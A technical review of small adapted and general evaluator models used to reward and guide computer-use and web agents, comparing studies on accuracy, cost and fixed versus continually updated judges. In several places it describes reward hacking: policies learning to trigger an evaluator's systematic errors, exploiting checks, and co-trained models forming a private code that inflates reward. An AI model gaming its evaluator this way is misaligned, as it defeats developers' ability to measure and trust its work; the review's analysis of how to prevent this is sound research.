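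The untuned judge was probably working under its worst conditions. It had to see the whole attempt to label single steps, and when given all the screenshots, its J on this kind of software was close to 0. The theory for random errors predicts that a policy learns nothing from such a judge, which is consistent with the agent ending up roughly where it started. Sun and colleagues did not train an agent with GPT-4o, the general judge with the highest J in their tests, because they wanted a fully open system and considered the outside calls inefficient.

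The results also depended on how the training method used the judge's verdicts. Sun and colleagues adapted two earlier methods, including WebRL's, which used the adapted judge only to mark each attempt as a success or failure. Agents trained this way averaged a 21.8% success rate across five programs, compared with 32.2% for the full SEAgent method.

### Tuning a large judge for unfamiliar software

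*CODA* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, applied the same recipe to a much larger judge. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-72B on about 4,700 judgments by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, again keeping only those that matched the known outcomes. The judged attempts came from WebArena and OSWorld. Because the team wanted to train agents for scientific software, they tested the judge on 377 attempts from ScienceBoard, a benchmark that includes algebra, biochemistry, mapping and astronomy programs.

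They also tried three additions to the tuned judge. *Voting* runs the judge four times with some randomness and accepts an attempt only if all four verdicts are positive. *Mixed resolution* varies the size of the screenshots between votes, and the *ensemble* adds the untuned model to the vote. The last column, calculated from precision and recall, shows the number of false positives on ScienceBoard for every 100 made by the untuned judge.

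| Judge | AgentRewardBench: precision / recall (%) | ScienceBoard: precision / recall (%) | False positives left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 64.5 / 83.4 | 41.5 / 80.1 | 100 |
| Tuned | 73.5 / 79.0 | 43.7 / 80.1 | 91 |
| With voting | 76.1 / 79.5 | 58.6 / 75.3 | 47 |
| With mixed resolution | 78.9 / 77.4 | 65.7 / 77.9 | 36 |
| With ensemble | 81.2 / 76.8 | 69.5 / 74.2 | 29 |

Fine-tuning removed 9% of the judge's false positives on the scientific software benchmark and 38% on AgentRewardBench. Sun and colleagues call both benchmarks out-of-domain, but AgentRewardBench includes WebArena tasks, and so did the judge's training data. The difference suggests that labelled trajectories help mainly with software similar to their source. The paper's explanation is that tuning mostly improves recall, but recall falls or stays the same in its results.

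Voting helped far more on the unfamiliar software, roughly halving the tuned judge's false positives, although it added no knowledge of the domain. The rest were failures that passed all four votes, so they are more likely to be systematic errors, which a policy can learn to cause.

The judge then helped train a planner, a 32-billion-parameter model that decides what to do next while a separate fixed model carries out the clicks. The planner's original model succeeded on 7.6% of the ScienceBoard tasks. Planners trained separately for each program averaged 14.4%, and a single planner that learned from their successful attempts reached 21.0%. Again, no run changed only the judge. CODA's evaluator is also more than twice the size of the planner it supervised, so these results provide little evidence about small evaluators.

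### Step scores that guide an agent at run time

Some of the largest reported advantages for small evaluators come from using them to choose an agent's actions as it works, without training the agent. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) built 3- and 8-billion-parameter models for this purpose in *WEB-SHEPHERD*. They point out that an agent can't try booking a flight eight times and keep the best attempt, because each attempt may buy a ticket. The evaluator therefore has to judge each action before the agent takes it.

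Web-Shepherd first writes a checklist of subgoals for the task. For each proposed action, it writes some feedback and estimates whether each item is done, in progress or not done. The score is the average over the checklist of:

P(done) + 0.5 × P(in progress)

Suppose a checklist has three items. The model gives the first a 0.9 chance of being done and a 0.1 chance of being in progress, the second 0.2 and 0.6, and the third 0 and 0.1. The items score 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05, so the action scores 0.50.

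The training data contains about 40,000 pairs of actions, one better and one worse. People demonstrated the better actions. The worse ones are model choices that differed from the demonstration, after a filter removed some that did the same thing in a different way.

#### Accuracy on single steps

Kim and colleagues had each evaluator rank a person's action against four rejected ones, and counted the tasks in which it ranked the person's action first at every step. On WebArena, the 8B model did this on 85% of tasks and GPT-4o on 15%, even with the same checklists. All the WebArena percentages are multiples of 5, which suggests there were only 20 tasks. In that case, the 8B model succeeded on 17 and GPT-4o on 3.

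This measure magnifies differences between evaluators. On a ten-step task, an evaluator that picks the right action 98% of the time gets every step right 82% of the time, while one that is right 80% of the time does so 11% of the time. The test pairs also resemble Web-Shepherd's training data, since in both the action a person chose is counted as the right one. GPT-4o may lose points for preferring a different action that would also have worked.

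#### Success with guided search

The next test avoids this problem by measuring whether an agent finishes its tasks. At each step the policy proposes five actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest score. The table shows success rates (%) on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite.

| Policy | No search | GPT-4o-mini as evaluator | Web-Shepherd 3B | Web-Shepherd 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.64 | 24.24 | 32.12 | 34.55 |
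| GPT-4o | 31.52 | 26.67 | 36.97 | 39.39 |

The small adapted models guided the search clearly better than GPT-4o-mini, which made the stronger policy perform worse. Kim and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o as the evaluator in this search, so they compare the small models with it only on accuracy.

They describe guided search as a practical substitute for testing an evaluator in reinforcement learning, which they leave to future work because of the computation required. The substitute is imperfect because guided search doesn't change the policy's weights, so the policy can't learn to fool the evaluator. Shum and colleagues also found that their evaluators A and B were about equally good at selection but differed when used for training.

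### The case for keeping a general model

*OpenReward* (October 2025), however, found that trained reward models generally did worse than commercial judges until they could use tools. A plausible reason is that some verdicts depend on facts that aren't in the trajectory. Fine-tuning can teach a small model where to look on a screen but won't add much general knowledge. A tool such as web search can supply some of the missing facts.

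A developer can also adapt the evaluator's instructions instead of its weights. *AdaRubric* (March 2026) keeps a general model and writes criteria for each task, with reported gains of 6.8 to 8.5 points. Checklists also helped in Kim and colleagues' guided search, raising success from 15.75% to 24.24% with GPT-4o-mini as both policy and evaluator. Checklists alone didn't match the adapted models, but they require no training run and work with whichever general model is best at the time.

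#### Mistakes inherited from the teacher

Many small judges are trained on the verdicts of a larger one, so they can also learn its mistakes. SEAgent and CODA reduce this risk by discarding the teacher's verdicts that contradict known outcomes, but this filtering doesn't supply the correct verdicts. For example, if GPT-4o is the teacher and always accepts attempts that save a file in the wrong format, the filter removes all of those attempts, and the small judge has no training examples of that mistake.

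The source of the labels may explain much of the difference between the studies. WebRL's labels came from checks and Web-Shepherd's from human demonstrations, and both evaluators were more accurate than the GPT-4 models they were compared with. RoboReward, whose labels came mostly from human scores and deliberately altered videos, was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 mini. SEAgent's judge learned from GPT-4o and came close to matching it. OpenWebRL's judge learned from GPT-4.1 and matched it as a source of reward. The pattern is tentative because there are so few studies, but it makes sense that an evaluator needs labels the best general judge couldn't have supplied if it is to outperform that judge.

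#### Improving general models

General models also keep improving. In the Qwen Team's tests of coding evaluators, Qwen 3.7 Plus picked the best attempt more often than Qwen 3.6 Plus, though the difference was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. WebRL compared its evaluator with GPT-4 models, while SEAgent and Web-Shepherd compared theirs with GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. These general models are well out of date as of October 2026, so the comparisons are weak evidence of how an adapted evaluator would perform against a current judge.

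Small models have also improved, and a developer can repeat the fine-tuning on a newer one. The adapted model's advantage then depends on whether domain labels can fix the errors the general judge still makes. SEAgent's judge gained so much because its base model could hardly read a long series of screenshots. A newer base model without that weakness would gain less from the same 860 examples.

### Accuracy tests and trained agents

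The table separates the studies' several comparisons involving "adapted" evaluators, only some of which test the full claim that a small adapted evaluator can beat a large general judge. Companies don't publish the sizes of their commercial judges, but these models presumably have more than 8 billion parameters.

| Comparison | Accuracy on finished attempts or steps | Success of trained agents or policies |
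|---|---|---|
| Adapted against untuned, same size | SEAgent far ahead; CODA ahead on web tasks but barely on scientific software | OpenWebRL's judge far ahead; Wu and colleagues' model ahead in most tests; Huang and colleagues' verifier behind |
| Small adapted against larger open model | SEAgent far ahead of Qwen2.5-VL-72B with all screenshots | SEAgent ahead, 34.8% to 11.6% |
| Small adapted against commercial judge | WebRL and Web-Shepherd ahead of GPT-4 models; SEAgent behind GPT-4o with the same inputs | OpenWebRL level with GPT-4.1; RoboReward ahead of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |

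An adapted model is usually, but not always, better than its untuned version. That improvement alone is useful to a developer who has to use a small model because of cost or because the data can't leave the company.

Testing whether a small adapted evaluator beats a larger general judge requires training an agent with each. Only SEAgent, OpenWebRL and RoboReward clearly do this. SeekJudge also beat other judges, but it is unclear which models ran them. In SEAgent, the large judge could barely use its inputs, while OpenWebRL found a tie. RoboReward's robot trials left out GPT-5 mini, which was almost as accurate as the small evaluator. These experiments show that a small adapted evaluator can beat a poorly suited large one, but none shows it training a better agent than the strongest general judge of its time.

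### Cost and speed

If a small evaluator performs as well as a large judge and is cheaper, it's the better choice. Kim and colleagues estimate that Web-Shepherd costs about a tenth as much to run as GPT-4o-mini and a hundredth as much as GPT-4o. They assume a graphics processor rented at $1.19 an hour and an average of about 81,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens per instance. The estimate leaves out the cost of collecting the training data, and it depends on keeping the processor busy.

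The saving matters most when the evaluator scores every step. In OpenWebRL, GPT-4.1 judged each attempt once, for a total of about $545. If each attempt had ten steps and GPT-4.1 judged every step at the same price per verdict, the total would be about $5,450. Search can cost even more. Kim and colleagues put the cost of a search guided by GPT-4o at about $14,000 for WebArena's 812 tasks, or $17 per task.

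The cost of labels can cancel out the saving. Suppose a developer pays people $5 each to label 1,000 attempts, and the local judge costs a tenth of OpenWebRL's price per verdict. The developer recovers the $5,000 after about 440,000 verdicts, or ten training runs of OpenWebRL's size. Labels from automated checks or a larger model are much cheaper, but the checks must already exist, and the larger model will mislabel some attempts.

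An evaluator's speed depends on how much it has to read and write, as well as on its size. WebRL's evaluator only has to compare two probabilities, while Web-Shepherd writes feedback before it scores, and CODA's 72B judge may have to read the same attempt four times. In training, much of the judging can happen while the agents work, and Sun and colleagues found that running the tasks was the slowest part of CODA's pipeline. When an evaluator guides an agent at run time, slower judging delays the agent's next action.

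### Stable weights and changing software

A developer who runs a local evaluator also controls when it changes. A company can update or retire a hosted judge, and error rates the developer measured for the old version may not apply to the new one. This makes it harder to compare two training runs done months apart. A developer who saves the local evaluator's weights can use the same evaluator for both runs.

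The evidence is mixed on how well adapted evaluators work with software they weren't trained on. Web-Shepherd did well on WebArena, which its builders treat as outside its training distribution. SEAgent's judge was trained only on Chrome but supported training on four scientific programs, where the success rate of a newer version of UI-TARS rose by 7 to 11 points. CODA's tuning, by contrast, hardly improved its judge's precision on scientific software. One explanation is that a judge can apply its skill at reading a series of screenshots to any program, but still not know what a correct result looks like in an astronomy program.

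*WebArbiter* argues that checklist-based evaluators break when a page's layout or wording changes and often approve actions that only look right. This criticism comes from a paper that introduces a competing step judge, but Kim and colleagues report a related fault in their own model, which sometimes included a checklist item for a search filter that the website didn't have. An agent can't complete that item, so its score stays too low until someone corrects the checklist or retrains the evaluator.

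## Fixed evaluators and evaluators updated during training

A developer who adapts an evaluator before training has to use attempts by existing agents. As training changes the policy, its attempts gradually stop resembling the ones the evaluator learned from. A fixed evaluator can therefore become less accurate even if the policy never learns to exploit its mistakes.

### How a fixed evaluator loses accuracy

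Suppose a shopping agent sometimes fails to find the product and sometimes buys it in the wrong size. The evaluator accepts 5% of the first kind of failure and 50% of the second, which is harder to spot. It also rejects 10% of successes.

At the start, 80% of the agent's failures come from not finding the product. The false positive rate is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%, or 14%, and J is 0.76. After some training, the agent nearly always finds the product, and 80% of its remaining failures are wrong sizes. The false positive rate rises to 41% and J falls to 0.49 only because the agent has stopped making the mistakes that were easy to catch.

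Successes can also become harder to recognise, as with the rule-based maths checkers that rejected more correct answers as the models got stronger.

Few studies have measured this effect directly in agents. Doing so requires labelled attempts from several stages of training, with a separate error rate for each stage. Yang and colleagues tested their web judge on attempts from different stages, but its agreement with GPT-4.1 is averaged over all of them.

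### Updating the evaluator in a loop

Developers can instead keep training the evaluator alongside the policy. The policy attempts a batch of tasks, and the developer gathers information about those attempts, such as new labels or the results of a consistency test. The evaluator trains on that information, the policy trains on the evaluator's rewards, and the cycle repeats. Some methods update the policy before the evaluator.

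The source of the new information matters most. If the shopping evaluator labelled the new attempts itself, it would mark half of the wrong-size purchases as successes, and training on those labels would reinforce the mistake.

Four methods from 2026 use different sources. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) and *ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) train agents that act over several steps. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) and *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (RACE; Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) train models that answer a single prompt, so their results are only indirect evidence about agents. In the table, a *rubric* is a list of criteria for scoring an answer or action.

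| Study | What the loop updates | Source of new information | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A model that scores steps | Checks of the final outcome | Desktop tasks and a text game; also single-turn coding |
| Tian and colleagues | A model that writes rubrics and scores steps | Checks of the final answer | Answering questions by searching |
| Chu and colleagues | A reward model | Pairs of answers made in ways that should differ in quality | Single-turn questions and writing |
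| Chen and colleagues | A rubric writer, with a fixed judge | The fixed judge's own rankings | Single-turn maths, coding, reasoning and knowledge |

### RLAnything: step scores tied to a check

In RLAnything, a reward model gives each step of an attempt three separate verdicts, S, each +1 for a good step or −1 for a bad one. The benchmark's check supplies the outcome, O, which is +1 for success and −1 for failure. The policy's reward for a step is:

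R = O + λ × (mean of the verdicts)

λ is normally 1. The policy attempts each task eight times, and its advantages compare the rewards of different attempts at the same step number.

The algorithm also uses R to train the reward model. Each verdict receives a reward of R × S, which the algorithm standardises across the three verdicts on the step. If an attempt fails and the verdicts on one step are +1, +1 and −1, their mean is 1/3, so R is −2/3. The two positive verdicts then receive −2/3 each and the negative one receives +2/3, which makes the reward model more likely to rate that step as bad.

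At λ = 1, the verdicts can never outweigh the check because their mean can't exceed 1. But if all three verdicts agree, they earn the same reward, so standardising the rewards leaves no training signal. The reward model therefore gets no direct correction on the steps where it is consistently wrong.

If λ is too large, the verdicts outweigh the outcome in R, and the reward model learns only to agree with the majority of its own verdicts. With three verdicts and λ = 4, for example, even a split vote contributes 4/3 to R, more than the outcome does. Wang and colleagues tested different values of λ for the reward model on ALFWorld, a text game set in a household.

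| λ for the reward model | Accuracy on steps (%) | Accuracy on outcomes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 51.8 | 62.5 |
| 1 | 55.5 | 62.4 |
| 4 | 57.4 | 60.2 |

Before training, the accuracies were 47.0% and 59.6%. Learning from its own majority raised the reward model's step accuracy, which the study measured as agreement with a stronger model about single steps, but hardly improved its prediction of outcomes. These differences may be partly noise, because by the same algebra λ = 1/4 and λ = 1 give the reward model identical updates, yet their step accuracies differ by 3.7 points.

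Wang and colleagues also prove that if J for the verdicts is above 0, steps from successful attempts will almost always score higher than steps from failed ones, given enough verdicts per step. The probability of this is at least 1 − e^(−mJ²/4), where m is the number of verdicts per step. At J = 0.2, a 95% guarantee takes about 300 verdicts per step, while with three verdicts the guaranteed probability is only about 3%.

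A second theorem shows that tasks the policy nearly always passes or nearly always fails give the reward model an unbalanced training set. The full system therefore rewrites tasks to be harder when the policy's success rate exceeds 80% and easier when it falls below 20%.

#### Results with a fixed and an updated reward model

The table shows success rates (%). On OSWorld, the policy and the reward model both started as Qwen3-VL-8B. On ALFWorld, the policy had 7 billion parameters and the reward model had 14 billion.

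| Training | OSWorld, trained categories | OSWorld, other categories | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 | 16.1 | 39.0 | 44.9 |
| Fixed reward model | 48.3 | 19.8 | 51.1 | 59.3 |
| Updated reward model | 49.6 | 20.0 | 55.6 | 61.8 |
| Updated reward model and rewritten tasks | 52.1 | 21.3 | 60.2 | 63.6 |

Only comparing the second and third rows isolates the effect of updating the reward model. Updating it helped slightly in all four columns. The 230 tasks in the first column appear to be the training tasks. On the 139 OSWorld tasks from other categories, the gain of 0.2 points is less than one task. The ALFWorld gains amount to about six tasks out of 140 and three out of 134.

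The updated reward model's step accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.7% on OSWorld and from 47.0% to 52.4% on ALFWorld. The fixed model's accuracy was identical before and after policy training, so the test attempts presumably stayed the same. The figures therefore can't show whether a fixed evaluator becomes less accurate on new attempts as the policy changes.

Wang and colleagues also trained a policy on the updated reward model's step scores alone, and it did better than one trained on the checks alone. This could help developers train on tasks that have no checks. But the reward model had learned from the checks first, so developers would still need them for some tasks.

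In the single-turn coding experiments, the reward model wrote unit tests. Updating it raised the share of correct tests on one benchmark from 27.8% to 73.3%, but the policy's success rate rose only from 38.8% to 40.0%.

### ARCO: step scores that add up to the outcome

ARCO's agents answer questions that require several facts. For example, an agent might have to find where Sergei Tokarev was a professor and when that university was founded. The agent can search three or six times, depending on the dataset, through a few paragraphs supplied with the question before it has to answer. This takes several steps but is far simpler than operating a computer.

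For each action, the rubric model writes three criteria, scores the action on each from −1 to 1, and averages them into a step score s. The outcome R is 1 if the answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. The rubric model's main loss for an attempt is:

(sum of the step scores − R)²

Suppose three steps score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the answer is right. The sum is 0.6, the loss is 0.16, and the update pushes the sum towards 1. Scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would give the same loss as 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, so the loss doesn't determine which step gets the credit. How the model divides the credit depends on patterns across many attempts and on its initial training, in which it copied scores from GPT-5.4. A KL penalty keeps the criteria close to their initial wording. Without it, the model could lower the loss by writing meaningless criteria.

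Faults in the check also affect the scores. An agent that guesses the right year without searching gets an outcome of 1, so the loss pushes the scores for that lucky guess towards a total of 1.

To train the policy, Tian and colleagues add up the scores from the current step to the end and subtract the batch average for steps at the same position. For the first few epochs, they reward only the outcome while the rubric model learns from the policy's new attempts.

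The table shows exact-match accuracy (%) with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B as policies. Search-R1 bases its reward only on the outcome, RaR uses a fixed judge to score whole attempts against a fixed rubric, and AgentPRM uses a fixed model to score each step.

| Method | HotpotQA, Qwen / Llama | 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen / Llama | MuSiQue, Qwen / Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 34.4 / 18.4 | 47.8 / 26.0 | 19.4 / 9.4 |
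| Search-R1 | 39.4 / 34.6 | 63.4 / 58.2 | 24.8 / 18.8 |
| RaR | 38.0 / 29.6 | 61.4 / 53.8 | 26.6 / 16.0 |
| AgentPRM | 38.6 / 29.4 | 62.0 / 49.6 | 25.8 / 16.6 |
| ARCO | 42.8 / 36.4 | 65.2 / 59.6 | 27.4 / 21.6 |

ARCO beat the fixed step scorer by 1.6 to 10.0 points. The two also differ in ways other than whether the scorer is updated during training, and the main ablations don't freeze ARCO's scorer. One ablation replaces the generated criteria with three fixed criteria for each dataset, which lowered performance by 4.8 points on HotpotQA with Qwen.

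ARCO's lead over the best competing method in each column is smaller, at 0.8 to 2.8 points. With 500 test questions per dataset, no single lead of that size is convincing, but ARCO leads in all six columns. The plain outcome reward beat both fixed evaluators in five of the six columns, so adding a fixed evaluator to a reliable check can make training worse.

The updated evaluator didn't need to be large. With Qwen3-4B as the policy, rubric models of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters led to HotpotQA scores of 42.8, 42.4, 42.8 and 42.0. Tian and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may adapt more easily as the policy changes.

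### J-Zero: labels from how each answer was made

When there is no check on the answers, an evaluator needs another source of new information. J-Zero uses two language models and a judge, which is an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model. The Challenger writes difficult tasks, the Solver answers them, and the judge scores the answers. In each of ten rounds, the Challenger and Solver train while the judge stays fixed, and then the judge trains on pairs of answers.

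Chu and colleagues label the pairs by how the answers were produced. The Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has practised answering. An answer assembled from solved subtasks counts as better than the Solver's direct answer. The judge learns to give the supposedly better answer y⁺ a higher score than the worse one y⁻ by minimising:

−log σ(J(y⁺) − J(y⁻))

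Here J is the judge's score for an answer, unrelated to the Youden index, and σ turns the difference into a probability.

These labels don't depend on the judge's opinion, but they can be wrong. In a check with Claude Opus 4.8, the Solver's answer won 87.9% of comparisons with the Challenger's in the first round and about 66% later, as the tasks became harder. The assembled answer won only 21.1% of its comparisons in the first round and didn't pass 50% until the fourth, though it later reached 70–80%. The judge trained on equal numbers of both kinds of pair, so only about 55% of its labels were right in the first round.

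Updating the judge during training still helped. Below, "checkable" tasks cover maths, general reasoning and instruction following, and "open-ended" tasks cover writing and general requests. Other language models graded the open-ended tasks.

| Judge | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, fixed | 52.72 | 16.37 | 34.54 |
| 8B, updated | 54.38 | 20.81 | 37.59 |
| 3B, fixed | 52.06 | 19.58 | 35.82 |
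| 3B, updated | 52.62 | 22.33 | 37.48 |

The run with the fixed 8B judge improved as fast as the run with the updated judge for three rounds, then levelled off. This is the clearest comparison of a fixed and an updated evaluator among the four studies, because only the judge's training differed between the runs. The gains are larger on open-ended tasks than on tasks with known answers, but on open-ended tasks the policy could have learned what language-model graders in general reward.

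The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, an independent test in which reward models pick the better of two answers, rose from 92.61% to 93.95%. Most of the gain came from pairs where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, on which accuracy rose from 85.08% to 89.85%. Accuracy on the easiest pairs fell slightly. A judge that is less influenced by style should be harder to exploit, so the small average gain could matter more than it appears to.

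### RACE: new criteria for a fixed judge

RACE updates only the evaluator's criteria. A single Qwen3-8B model serves as both policy and rubric writer, and a fixed judge with 1.7 billion parameters scores answers against the rubrics.

When the answers in a group differ but their scores are nearly the same, Chen and colleagues exclude the group from policy training and save its highest- and lowest-scored answers. They then train the rubric writer to widen the gap between those two answers' scores. Suppose the old rubric gave the answers 0.82 and 0.80. A new rubric that gives them 0.90 and 0.60 earns the maximum reward of 1, while one that scores the second answer at least 0.05 above the first earns −1.

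The method therefore penalises a rubric that corrects the judge's mistaken ranking. If the two answers tied, a tie-breaking rule determines which one the new rubric should favour, and that choice may be unrelated to quality. The loop uses no outside labels that could correct these errors.

Policies trained with RACE averaged 73.0 across eight benchmarks, compared with 71.0 for policies trained with fixed rubrics written by GPT-4.1 and 70.1 for those trained with fixed rubrics written by Qwen3-8B. RACE beat the GPT-4.1 rubrics on all eight benchmarks.

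That 2.0-point lead also depends on RACE's filter, which removes some groups from the policy's training. Without the filter, the policy's average fell to 70.8, slightly below the result for GPT-4.1's fixed rubrics. The main ablations don't include fixed rubrics with the filter, a comparison that would have shown how much the updates contribute.

The timing of rubric updates also affected performance. RACE starts updating the rubrics when too many groups earn high, nearly identical scores, and stops when the rubrics no longer improve. Switching between policy and rubric training on a fixed 50-step schedule lowered the average to 71.3. Policy training between rubric updates lasted an average of 27.0 steps in the first half of training and 21.4 in the second, which suggests that rubrics went out of date faster as the policy improved.

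The fixed judge still limited performance. On JudgeBench, which tests how well judges recognise the better answer, RACE's rubrics scored 35.0 with the small judge and 62.2 with GPT-5.4.

### The case for freezing the evaluator

In *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a fixed evaluator for chemistry tasks, which are not agent tasks. For example, the policy translates a molecule's formula into a description. A frozen copy of the same model then calculates how likely the original formula is given that description, and this likelihood is the reward. They froze the copy to save computation and keep the reward stable.

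If the policy and the evaluator in Kong and colleagues' set-up both trained on the round-trip reward, they could develop a private code in which a wrong description reliably leads back to the right formula. The reward would rise while the descriptions became useless to a chemist. A frozen evaluator can't learn such a code, but it can still reward a description that simply repeats the formula, so Kong and colleagues add a format check.

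Updating the evaluator during training also makes credit assignment harder, especially in PPO. After an update, the PPO critic's reward predictions are out of date, so an ordinary attempt can look unusually good or bad. This is less of a problem in GRPO, provided the same version of the evaluator scores every attempt in a group.

Updating the evaluator also makes training curves harder to interpret. If an update raises the evaluator's acceptance rate from 40% to 50% on the same attempts, the reward rises by 10 points even though the agent hasn't improved. Comparing two runs whose evaluators have diverged requires an independent test, because their rewards aren't comparable.

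The results above are also a reason for developers to start with a fixed evaluator. In RLAnything, training with the fixed reward model and the checks produced 7.9 of the 9.2 points gained on the OSWorld training tasks, and 12.1 of the 16.6 points gained on familiar ALFWorld tasks. Updating the reward model added the rest, but required training a second model.

Kong and colleagues didn't compare a frozen evaluator with one that learns during training, and list the comparison as an open question. Their argument for stability is plausible, but J-Zero's fixed judge shows that a stable reward can stop being useful.

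### Safeguards for an evaluator that keeps learning

When a good check exists, an outcome anchor, as in RLAnything and ARCO, is the strongest safeguard because it supplies information that neither the policy nor the evaluator can change. But the anchor is only as reliable as the check. If the policy finds a way to exploit the check, the evaluator will learn to reward that exploit.

One way to keep training stable is to delay updates to the evaluator. Kong and colleagues keep the evaluator fixed within each round, then use the newly trained weights for the next evaluator and reverse the direction of translation. On reaction tasks, performance kept improving over four such rounds. J-Zero also holds its judge fixed while the policy trains. Between updates, the policy gets a consistent reward, and the developer can test the evaluator before using it again. But if the new labels are wrong, delaying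 the update only delays the harm they cause.

Human labels that the evaluator never trains on can reveal that damage. The four studies mostly tested their updated evaluators against other models' judgments or public benchmarks. These tests may miss errors the evaluator makes on the current policy's attempts.

Deciding whether to accept an update to the evaluator can require few human labels. Suppose the old and new versions disagree on 30 of the policy's 200 most recent attempts. A person only has to label those 30 to compare the versions' accuracy, because both give the same verdict on the other 170. Suppose the new version is right on 21 of the 30. If the two versions were equally accurate, a difference at least that large would occur only about 4% of the time. Both versions may still share a mistake, so the person should also label some attempts that both accepted.
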